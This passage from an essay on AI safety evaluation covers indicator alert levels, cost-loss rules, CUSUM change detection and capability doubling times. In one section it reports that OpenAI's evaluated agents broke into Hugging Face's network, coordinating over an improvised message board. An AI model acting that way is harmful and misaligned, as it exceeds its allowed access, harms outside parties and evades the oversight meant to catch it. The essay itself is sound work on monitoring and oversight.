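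The critical level in Anthropic's policy is a doubled rate of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy compares the current rate with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI has to be a plausible cause of the increase. Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling by the time it published the index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reports that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) gives 1.7 times for the later Haiku 5.5. So the work led by Claude had grown at least 26-fold in six months, but the rate of progress had not yet doubled.

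Those two results are compatible, because the index measures who does the work and the critical level concerns how quickly the models improve. Suppose the index gives shares of working time. Out of every 100 hours, Claude leads 26, collaborates on 64 and contributes little to the other 10. If the work it leads goes five times as fast and the work it shares goes 1.5 times as fast, the 100 hours shrink to 5.2 + 42.7 + 10 = 57.9, an overall speed-up of 1.7. If Claude sped up only the work it leads, the overall speed-up could never exceed 1.35, because the other 74 hours would remain. Limited computing power for experiments would reduce these figures further. The index could therefore be a useful early sign, but it doesn't directly show the rate of progress.

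Anthropic's answer may also have been the wrong one to compare the index with. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its results on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's main figure, which is that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimates a factor close to two but considers anything from 1.3 to 3 possible. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with considerable uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae says METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

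METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judges that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the doubling threshold. Anthropic has said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

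If METR is right, a developer would have been correct to treat the rise in the index as a reason for a full evaluation in August, and wrong to dismiss the index on the grounds that progress had not doubled. But METR's estimate has problems. The capability index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The interval also includes values above and below two, so whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold remains uncertain.

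Outsiders can't easily resolve the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that the details would help others go faster. He promises Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands against its policy.

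Informal polls on Slack took even less effort and did much worse. In them, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, around six times the acceleration that METR found. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity is not the same as company-wide progress. In an earlier survey of AI use, METR (2026) separated the time people save from the value of what they produce. People may use AI to quickly finish many extra tasks that they would not otherwise have thought worth doing, which raises measured speed much more than value.

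Anthropic had relied on a staff survey before, in its February risk report. METR (2026) reviewed that report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey had a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that could influence the answers. An assessment can take months of expert work and still depend on a weak measurement.

### When the full evaluation is wrong

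In both cases, the full evaluation's result was uncertain enough that it could have been the source of a disagreement with the indicator. A developer that always assumes the indicator is wrong may make a good one worse. Suppose 10 checkpoints have reached the critical level and a perfect indicator flags only those 10, but the full evaluation identifies only six because of poor elicitation. The evaluators will record six correct warnings and four false alarms, and may raise the alert level to eliminate the supposed false alarms.

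Errors that the two tests share are harder to notice. If the model refuses to cooperate in both tests, or both use the same inadequate scaffold, the indicator may miss the same four of ten crossings as the full evaluation. Evaluators will then see only the other six, all flagged, and report a sensitivity of 100% when the true figure is 60%. More cases with the same error would only make them more confident in the wrong number. Evaluators can reduce this risk by having a separate team run some of the full evaluations with its own tools and elicitation methods.

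They can also repeat some full evaluations to see how often the result stays the same. If two teams working independently disagree about one model in five near the critical level, no indicator can be expected to agree with either team on many more than four in five of those models. The repeats should include a random sample of the cases in which the indicator and the full evaluation agreed. If only the disagreements are repeated, any changed result will turn a disagreement into an agreement, and the indicator will seem to improve even if the second evaluation is no better than the first.

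## Setting the level that triggers a full evaluation

The right alert level for an indicator depends on how likely a crossing was before the test and how harmful a missed crossing would be compared with the burden of running a full evaluation, as well as on the indicator's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for weighing these factors, because they face the same choice when a possible storm might justify an evacuation.

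### The cost rule

Let C be the cost of a full evaluation, p the probability that the model has crossed the critical level, and L the expected loss if it has crossed and nobody notices. Without a full evaluation, the expected loss is pL. With one, the developer pays C and loses nothing more, assuming that the evaluation finds every crossing and that safeguards then prevent the harm. The developer should therefore run the evaluation when pL is greater than C, or

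p > C/L

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, answering the boy's call costs $60. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $600 in total. The boy should call for help whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his calls could then be false alarms.

For a developer, C includes staff, computing power and the cost of delay. L is much harder to estimate. It is the harm that a missed crossing could cause, multiplied by the chance that this harm occurs before a later test detects the crossing.

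### A worked example

In the earlier example of 200 checkpoints, 10 had crossed the critical level, so the probability of a crossing was 5% before anyone looked at the indicator. The indicator flagged 28 checkpoints, of which 9 had crossed, so the probability after an alarm is 9/28, or 32%. Among the 172 it did not flag, one had crossed, which is 0.6%. The general formula for the probability after an alarm is

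prior × sensitivity / (prior × sensitivity + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

which here is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 32% again.

If a miss costs 50 times as much as a full evaluation, C/L is 2%. A flagged checkpoint's risk is far above 2% and an unflagged checkpoint's is below it, so the developer should fully evaluate only flagged checkpoints. If a miss costs 200 times as much, C/L is 0.5%. Even an unflagged checkpoint's risk is above that, so the developer should fully evaluate every checkpoint. The following table gives the total cost for all 200 checkpoints, counting one full evaluation as 1.

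| Cost of a miss | Evaluate none | Evaluate flagged checkpoints | Evaluate all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 200 |
| 20 | 200 | 48 | 200 |
| 50 | 500 | 78 | 200 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 228 | 200 |

This indicator is worth following only if the loss from a miss is between about 3 and 172 times the cost of an evaluation. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, notes that a forecast is worth most when C/L equals the base rate, which here means a loss of 20 times the cost of an evaluation. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) shows the same limits in real rainfall forecasts. A single yes-or-no forecast was no better than acting on the base rate for users with a very high or very low C/L. A probability forecast helped a much wider range of users.

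The result also depends on how well evaluators know the indicator's sensitivity. The 90% estimate comes from catching nine of ten crossings, which is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 61%. At 61%, an unflagged checkpoint has a 2.2% chance of having crossed, which is above the 2% threshold. A cautious developer would therefore have to evaluate every checkpoint even if a miss cost only 50 times as much as an evaluation, at least until it had tested the indicator on more crossings.

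The prior probability differs between checkpoints too. For a minor update with a prior of 0.5%, the probability rises to 4% after an alarm and falls to 0.06% without one. For a large new training run with a prior of 30%, it rises to 79% after an alarm and falls to 4.5% without one. If the bar for a full evaluation is 2%, the large run needs one with or without an alarm.

### Are cheap triggers an excuse for testing less?

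Reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews make it reasonable to suspect that developers will use indicators mainly to avoid expensive tests. Outsiders can use the cost rule to check. In the example, skipping 172 full evaluations saves $12.9 million but misses one crossing, so it is worthwhile only if a missed crossing costs less than $12.9 million.

If a missed crossing had even a one in 10,000 chance of causing $200 billion of damage, which OpenAI defines as severe harm, L would be $20 million. That would pay for about 267 evaluations at $75,000 each, so the developer would have to evaluate all 200 checkpoints. The rule can therefore require more testing than any developer does now.

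A developer could still choose its inputs to get the answer it wants. The $75,000 covers only automated tests. If specialists' time brought the cost to $500,000, the same L would equal the cost of 40 evaluations, and the indicator's result would again determine whether to run one. The developer could also assume a smaller chance of disaster. It should therefore publish its estimates of C and L before it sees the indicator's results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that none of the twelve companies it assessed expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. But a company that skips full evaluations on checkpoints with a 0.6% chance of having crossed the capability threshold is acting as though a miss would cost less than 172 full evaluations, and a regulator can ask it to defend that figure.

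A developer that cannot evaluate every checkpoint could apply the stronger safeguards to all of them, or find a better indicator. Raising the indicator's sensitivity from 90% to 92% would lower the probability that an unflagged checkpoint has crossed the threshold to 0.47%, just under the 0.5% bar. But nobody has observed enough crossings to tell 92% from 90%, so a developer should not rely on so narrow a margin.

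### Allowing for errors in the full evaluation

Suppose the full evaluation finds only a share s of true crossings. On average it then prevents a loss of spL instead of pL, and the rule becomes

p > C/(sL)

If s is 80%, a bar of 2% rises to 2.5%, and a bar of 0.5% rises to 0.63%. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, derive a more general version for medical tests that also give false positives. In terms of AI evaluations, let f be the share of models below the critical level that the full evaluation wrongly places above it, and let W be the cost of safeguards that a model did not need. The rule is then

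p > (C + fW)/(sL + fW)

where L is the loss avoided after paying for the safeguards. If a miss costs 50 evaluations, needless safeguards cost 10, s is 80% and f is 5%, the bar is 3.7%.

A worse full evaluation prevents less harm each time it is run, so fewer runs are justified. But the sensible response is usually to improve the evaluation.

The correction is also easy to apply twice by mistake. If the developer estimated p from past full evaluations that also missed a fifth of crossings, p already excludes those crossings, and the developer should compare it directly with C/L. In the example where the loss from a miss equals the cost of 200 evaluations, the bar (C/L) is 0.5%. The 172 unflagged checkpoints have a p of 0.58%, so they all need a full evaluation. If the developer corrected the bar to 0.63%, it would wrongly skip all of them.

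Sometimes the probability is so high that the developer shouldn't wait for the evaluation. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives doctors two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor neither tests nor treats, and above the upper one, the doctor treats without testing. For a full evaluation that gives no false positives, the upper threshold is

(W − C)/(W + (1 − s)L)

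With the same costs and s at 80%, this is 45%. The developer should run a full evaluation if the probability is between 2.5% and 45%. If it is higher, the developer should apply the safeguards immediately, because the risk that the evaluation will wrongly clear a dangerous model is too great. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra when it tightened controls weeks before it had a final answer.

### Turning the probability into a score

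This section has so far treated the indicator as an alarm that is either on or off. Most indicators produce a score, though, and a model just above the alert level is less likely to have crossed than one far above it. Evaluators can fit a curve to their validation cases that relates the score S to the probability P that a model has crossed, such as ln(P/(1 − P)) = μ + γS from the comparison of training methods. They can then find the score at which P reaches the bar.

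In that comparison, 10% of models with a score of 50% had reached the critical level, and γ was 0.12 per percentage point. With these values, the curve reaches 2% at a score of 36% and 0.5% at a score of 24%. For the new training method, which was worth about 15 points, the alert levels would be 21% and 9%. These levels cover only the chance that a model has already crossed the critical level, so they still need a buffer for further growth during the evaluation. The curve is also least reliable at its lower end. A validation set will contain very few crossings at such low scores, so the alert levels depend heavily on the curve's assumed shape.

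*The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* (Mungan) shows that when a medical test gives a continuous result, the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Treating the test's sensitivity and specificity as fixed leads doctors to test too little. If the curve above describes checkpoints with a prior of 5%, a large training run with a prior of 30% has odds about eight times as high at every score. This has the same effect as adding about 17 points to the score, so the alert level for the 2% bar falls from 36% to about 18%. A developer should write down separate levels for large runs and minor updates in advance, so that nobody chooses the prior after seeing the score.

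### Combining indicators

Two indicators can miss fewer crossings than one if the developer runs a full evaluation when either raises an alarm. Suppose each has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and their errors are independent. Both miss a crossing only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so the combined sensitivity is 99%. Both stay silent on 81% of the checkpoints below the critical level (0.9 × 0.9), so the false-alarm rate rises to 19%. Böttcher and Felder also give formulas for requiring both tests to be positive, or a majority of three. With a prior of 5%, the results are:

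| Alarm when | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Probability after an alarm | Probability after none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator flags | 90% | 10% | 32% | 0.58% |
| Either of two flags | 99% | 19% | 22% | 0.06% |
| Both of two flag | 81% | 1% | 81% | 1.0% |
| Two of three flag | 97.2% | 2.8% | 65% | 0.15% |

If a miss is as bad as running 200 full evaluations, a single indicator is useless because the developer would still have to evaluate unflagged checkpoints. With the "either" rule, the developer can skip them. Requiring a majority of three indicators also brings the probability for unflagged checkpoints below 0.5%, with far fewer false alarms. If both of two indicators flag a checkpoint, the 81% probability is high enough to justify immediate safeguards, given the losses assumed above. A developer can therefore use "either" to trigger the full evaluation and "both" to trigger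 safeguards.

All of these gains require the indicators' errors to be independent. Böttcher and Felder assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because test manufacturers rarely report how their tests overlap, but they warn that real results may be correlated. For example, two hacking benchmarks that use the same scaffold will both fail if a model can't operate it. If two indicators always miss the same crossings but raise false alarms independently, the "either" rule's sensitivity stays at 90%, while its false-alarm rate nearly doubles to 19%.

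Even if only half of each indicator's misses come from a shared cause, the combined sensitivity is about 95%, and misses are five times as common as they would be if the indicators missed independently. Validation data will rarely reveal this overlap. Among ten crossings, each indicator should miss only about one, and whether they miss the same one is little evidence of a shared cause. It is safer to choose indicators that could fail for different reasons, such as a test of attack steps and a probe on the model's activations, and to assume some overlap anyway.

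### Allowing for weak elicitation in the cheap test

An indicator test usually runs with a simple scaffold, so the model scores lower than it could. If evaluators validated the indicator with the same scaffold, they don't need to lower the alert level to correct for this, because their validation curve already links these low scores to the results of well-elicited full evaluations. Lowering the level as well would count the gap twice.

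The alert level must change when the gap does. Suppose a better public scaffold appears after the validation study. On five existing models, it raises scores on the indicator's tasks by 4 to 12 points, while the indicator keeps its old scaffold. Attackers can then get more out of a model with any given indicator score, so evaluators should lower the alert level by about 12 points, from 36% to 24%. They should use the largest gain because the average gain would leave too little allowance for the models that benefit most. This is a stopgap until they can repeat the full evaluations with the new scaffold.

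Refusals need separate treatment because they can increase suddenly from one checkpoint to the next. If a model completes 25 of 100 tasks, refuses 20 and fails 55, its raw score is 25%. Leaving out the refusals gives 31%, and counting them all as successes gives 45%. If the alert level is 36%, whether the developer runs a full evaluation could depend on how evaluators count the refusals, so they should repeat those 20 tasks with a version of the model that rarely refuses.

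*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated twelve companies' policies on their accounts of elicitation. OpenAI scored 90%, but five companies scored 0% because their policies gave no indication that testers should match what attackers could do.

### Why people ignore alarms

The calculations so far assume that every alarm leads to a full evaluation, but hospitals have found that staff often stop responding to alarms. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports about 820 device alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, and cites studies in which more than 80% of alarms required no clinical action. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites false-alarm shares of 86% to 99.5% for patient monitors, and describes staff ignoring alarms or wrongly turning them off. According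 to *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, the US Food and Drug Administration has reported 566 alarm-related patient deaths.

In interviews for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, one nurse admitted to silencing an alarm without checking it if a patient had been there for days and the same alarm kept sounding. Another described a colleague who missed a sudden fall in blood pressure because someone had silenced the alarm. The patient survived but recovered less well than hoped. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes, however, that researchers have not established how strongly the number of alarms affects fatigue, or even agreed on how to measure it.

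This evidence applies most directly to programs that monitor training. A monitor that checks a million episodes a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand raises 1,000 false alarms a day. An indicator that triggers full evaluations might raise 28 alarms in a year, too few to tire staff in the same way. But each one takes weeks of work and may delay a release, and about two in three are false. If staff acted on only 70% of the alarms, the system's sensitivity would fall from 90% to 63%.

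One remedy is to raise the alert level so that people trust the remaining alarms. Roulston and Smith modelled this by assuming that people comply less often as a larger share of warnings proves false. In their simplest version, when precautions cost very little compared with the loss, it is best to issue a warning at a probability of about 58%, far above the cost-loss ratio (C/L). The UK's Met Office used a similar level, 60%, for early warnings of severe weather.

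However, the simplest version assumes that forecasts of every probability are equally common. When C/L is 1%, raising the warning level can cut expected costs by more than half if confident forecasts are common and people are moderately intolerant of false alarms. The saving is below 5% if confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. Crossings of a critical level are rare, so a developer would probably gain little by raising its alert level. A developer can do more by making the response compulsory, which a weather service can't do with the public.

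### What to settle before the first alarm

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Another team had seen an agent using the message board a month earlier. The on-call staff were free to let the evaluation continue, and they decided that it did not need to stop. This may not be a case of alarm fatigue, since it isn't clear that false alarms had made anyone complacent.

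OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a stricter procedure. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers. It claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but that is a judgement in hindsight. The June alert shows that reaching someone is not enough, so the expectation that staff pause when in doubt is the more important change.

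A capability indicator needs the same kind of rule, with deadlines in days. For the simulated hospital networks, with an alert level of 36%, a developer might adopt this plan:

- The system sends every alarm to the head of evaluations, the safety committee and one named person outside the development team, all on the same day.
- The developer gives no new users access to the model and does not resume training beyond the flagged checkpoint. The committee can lift these restrictions, but the team that wants to release the model cannot.
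- The full evaluation starts within five working days and ends within six weeks. If it misses either deadline, the developer treats the model as having reached the critical level.
- Nobody can raise the alert level while an alarm is open. At other times, a change requires new evidence about the critical level, a written reason and the committee's approval.

The plan also has to specify how well safeguards must work. Risk managers in other industries pair a key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for the level of risk, with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. For instance, once a model reaches the critical level, a developer might require safeguards to block 99% of expert attempts to make it produce an attack. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, no company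 scored above 10% for setting such measurable thresholds for deployment safeguards. The study also found that most policies don't make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto. OpenAI says its new protocol will specify who can pause activity, isolate systems and approve their return to service.

Developers need a fixed procedure for changing a level because they are most tempted to change it when a model has just exceeded it. The same study describes how xAI published a draft policy with specific capability thresholds, then removed them from the final version in August 2025. The previous month, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. xAI may have had another motive for removing them, but outsiders cannot tell without a published reason.

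To legitimately change an alert threshold, as Google has the right to do, a developer needs a record of what past alarms turned out to mean. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, built such a record for 461 intensive-care patients. They stored all the monitor data and alarm settings, and trained nurse scientists classified 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms under a fixed protocol, with 95% agreement between raters. A developer with 28 alarms a year could store its scores and classify each alarm in an afternoon. It could then test any proposed threshold on the stored scores to see which past alarms it would have missed.

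## Bounding the time to detection

The deadlines in a response plan begin when an alarm sounds. By then the model may have been above the alert level for weeks, because nobody had taken a reading or because the rise was too small to tell from noise. To know whether the safety buffer is large enough, a developer has to add up the whole detection delay and estimate how much the model could improve in that time.

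### Adding up the delay

Suppose a developer gives its testers a new checkpoint every 30 days. If the model passes the alert level just after one of these handovers, nobody measures it for almost 30 days. The average wait would be 15 days, but a bound has to allow for the longest. The testers run the indicator once a day on the new checkpoint and need about 14 days to be confident that a higher score isn't luck. The full evaluation takes 42 days. The safety committee then takes 14 days to reach a decision and switch on stronger safeguards. The total is

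30 + 14 + 42 + 14 = 100 days

The last 14 days are enough only if the safeguards already exist. If engineers started building them after the decision and needed eight weeks, the total would be 156 days. This is a good reason to start building safeguards when a model is forecast to need them, as OpenAI's policy requires.

These figures are for a capability, and alerts about behaviour can come much faster. Business Today reports delays of 15 to 30 minutes for OpenAI's monitoring of its training runs.

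### Growth rate times delay

Suppose a model's capability is A when it reaches the alert level, and doubles every T days. After a delay of D days, its capability is A × 2^(D/T). If the critical level is B doublings above the alert level, it lies at A × 2^B. The developer acts in time only if the first number is no larger than the second, which means

D/T ≤ B

Since 1/T is the growth rate in doublings per day, the growth rate times the delay must not exceed the safety buffer.

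Suppose an agent reaches the alert level when it can complete tasks that take a human expert four hours, and the critical level when it can complete eight-hour tasks. The buffer is one doubling, so the delay must be no longer than the doubling time. With a 100-day delay, an agent whose capability doubles every four months (about 122 days) gains 0.82 doublings and can do 7.1-hour tasks when the developer acts. If capability doubles every 89 days, the agent gains 1.12 doublings and can do 8.7-hour tasks, and the developer acts 11 days after it reached the critical level.

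The same condition applies to an indicator that rises by a steady number of points. In the earlier example, the alert level was 45%, the critical level was 60%, and scores rose by 5 points a month. The 15-point buffer was ample for a six-week evaluation alone, but scores rise by 16.4 points over the full 100 days, so the buffer is too small.

The developer can fix this by lowering the alert level or by acting faster. With an 89-day doubling time, it would have to lower the alert level from four hours to about 3 hours 40 minutes. That adds only some false alarms, but it helps only if the developer knows the doubling time.

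### How fast capabilities double

The best-known public estimates come from time horizons. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the agent is expected to complete half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) published revised estimates in which the best models' time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

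The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does the same for cyberattack skills, but uses the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. AISI also fitted its own trend to METR's data on software tasks since late 2024 and found a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with the newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, included.

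| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 100 days | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 0.51 doublings | 1.9 times |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 0.76 doublings | 2.6 times |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 1.12 doublings | 4.1 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 0.41 doublings | 1.7 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 0.70 doublings | 2.4 times |
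| AISI's fit to METR's data | 4.2 months | 0.78 doublings | 2.7 times |
| The same, with Mythos Preview | 4 months | 0.82 doublings | 2.8 times |

With a buffer of one doubling, the 100-day delay is short enough under every estimate except the 89-day one, while a six-month cycle is too long under all but two. At a doubling time of 89 days, a model that completed four-hour tasks at one evaluation could complete tasks of more than 16 hours by the start of the next.

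The 89-day figure is also one of the least certain. METR gives no confidence interval for it, and it depends on fewer models than the longer trends. The choice of tasks also matters a lot. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. Only 31 of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those.

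METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, and the doubling time since 2023 is now about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. Since the correction lowered the estimate for a recent model, the true doubling time since 2024 is probably somewhat longer than 89 days. A cautious developer would still plan for a doubling time close to 104 days, the bottom of the interval.

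AISI's revised estimate shows that a fixed testing schedule can become too slow. A developer with a buffer of one doubling and a delay of 200 days would have satisfied the condition in November 2025, when AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months, or about 243 days. Three months later AISI's estimate was 143 days, and the same plan would have failed by almost two months. The developer should therefore recalculate the doubling time whenever new results come in. Google reserves the right to test more often if progress is faster than its buffer allows for.

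New results may not resolve this, because the newest models are too capable for the existing tests to measure well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. AISI's longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than AISI's earlier trends predicted, and AISI cannot yet tell whether these results are a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

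None of these figures applies directly to biological weapons or to a developer's own indicator. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different absolute levels. The published trends track the best model from any company, whereas a developer needs to know how fast its own checkpoints improve. The developer can estimate this from its indicator's past readings and use the published figures as a check.

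### Telling a rise from noise

Testers in the 100-day example needed 14 days to be sure that the score had really risen. That figure comes from CUSUM (cumulative sum), a statistical method that factories have long used to detect when a machine starts making faulty parts.

The older method, Walter Shewhart's control chart, raises an alarm when a single measurement falls outside fixed limits. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains that the chart ignores all earlier measurements and can be very slow to detect a small change. In the 1950s the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements.

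Suppose the testers run a fresh batch of 300 tasks every day, and the alert level is 36%. They want to distinguish a model that scores 33% on average from one that scores 36%. Daily scores vary with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so one good day means little. CUSUM works as follows:

1. Describe the readings before and after the change. Here both are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 3 points, with means of 33% and 36%.
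2. For each new reading x, calculate ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)), where p₁ is the probability density of that reading after the change and p₀ its density before. The result is positive if the reading fits the higher level better. With these numbers it simplifies to (x − 34.5)/3.
3. Add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, set it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

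Six days of readings might look like this:

| Day | Score | Amount added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 36% | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 39% | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 36% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 39% | +1.5 | 3.5 |

Without step 3, months of ordinary scores would push the total far below zero, and a real rise would first have to cancel all of that. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) writes steps 2 and 3 as one formula, in which Λ is the running total:

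Λₙ = max(0, Λₙ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₙ)/p₀(xₙ)))

The threshold, h, depends on how many false alarms the developer will accept. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) shows that setting h to ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ readings between false alarms. For one false alarm in 1,000 days of daily readings, h is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The guarantee is conservative, so a team that simulates its own readings can usually set the threshold a little lower.

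Once the model has reached the higher level, each reading adds a certain amount on average. This amount, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much information one reading gives about the change. The average delay is approximately

ln γ / information per reading

For normally distributed readings, the information is the square of the rise divided by twice the square of the standard deviation. Here that is 9/18 = 0.5, so the delay is 6.9/0.5, or about 14 readings. A Shewhart chart with the same rate of false alarms would take about 55 readings.

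The delay depends heavily on the size of the rise. If the testers tuned CUSUM to a 6-point rise, it would detect a rise of that size within three or four readings, but a method tuned to a 1.5-point rise would need about 55. Reducing false alarms lengthens the delay much less, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ. Going from one false alarm in 1,000 readings to one in 10,000 adds fewer than five readings to the delay.

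No other method with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM, by the definition of worst case that the statistician Gary Lorden used in 1971. He took the average delay for each day on which the change might happen and each possible run of readings before it, and defined the worst case as the longest of these averages. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains that he proved CUSUM close to optimal by this standard when false alarms are very rare. *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) then proved it optimal for any rate of false alarms.

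Lorden's worst-case delay is an average over the readings that follow the change, so the testers will sometimes wait longer than 14 days. In this example, about one rise in twenty would take four weeks or more to detect. Allowing 28 days instead of 14 brings the total delay to 114 days, which is still within the buffer if capability doubles every four months.

The testers could also avoid most of this wait by running all 14 batches on the first day instead of one a day for two weeks, since a checkpoint doesn't change while they test it. At $2 a task, the cost is $8,400 either way. The total delay falls from 100 days to 87, which is just short enough even for a doubling time of 89 days. They can't do this with incident reports or records of how staff use AI, which accumulate only as people work.

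CUSUM also assumes that the readings are independent. If every batch contained the same 300 tasks, a model that happened to be good at those tasks would score too high every day, and repeating the batch would not reveal the error. Changing the harness has a similar effect, so after any change the testers should measure the ordinary score again and restart the total from zero.

### Jumps and new tools

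The condition D/T ≤ B assumes that capability grows at a known, steady rate. If it can also jump by J doublings at once, the buffer has to cover both:

J + D/T ≤ B

With a buffer of one doubling, a delay of 100 days and a doubling time of four months, J can be at most 0.18 doublings, so the bound fails if a jump lengthens the tasks the agent can complete by more than about 13%. If the jump is larger than the buffer, the model can go from below the alert level to above the critical level between two readings, and even an immediate evaluation would then happen after the model had passed the critical level.

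Steps of that size do occur between releases. On its original set of tasks, METR estimated a time horizon of 122 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about two months later. This is an increase of 1.2 doublings. Some of it is because Opus models are larger than Sonnet models, and both estimates are very uncertain. But a developer that tested only its releases would have seen the buffer disappear in one step.

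A jump can also happen between two checkpoints of the same model. AISI tests long attacks on two simulated company networks. No model had completed the harder one until AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Better metrics can smooth out some jumps, as the dispute over emergence suggests, but the buffer has to cover the rest. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring that can both extrapolate trends and detect jumps.

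A new tool can have the same effect even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a developer tests a model, releases it, and stops training it. Three months later someone publishes a much better scaffold, and every user can do more with the model the same day. If the developer takes readings only for new checkpoints, it will never measure the gain.

Even small differences in tools can use up what is left of the buffer. On the same tasks, METR estimated a time horizon for OpenAI's o3 model of 94 minutes with one version of its testing software and 78 minutes with another. The difference is 0.27 doublings, more than the 0.18 available for jumps in the example. Larger token budgets matter too. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates time horizons, so it can compare results over time. It allows up to 100 million in its tests on simulated networks and expects performance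 to keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models.

The developer should reduce the buffer by the gain it expects from better tools before it calculates the maximum delay. If tools might add 0.3 doublings before the next test, a buffer of one doubling shrinks to 0.7. That allows a delay of 85 days if the doubling time is four months, or 62 days if it is 89 days.

### When the indicator stays silent

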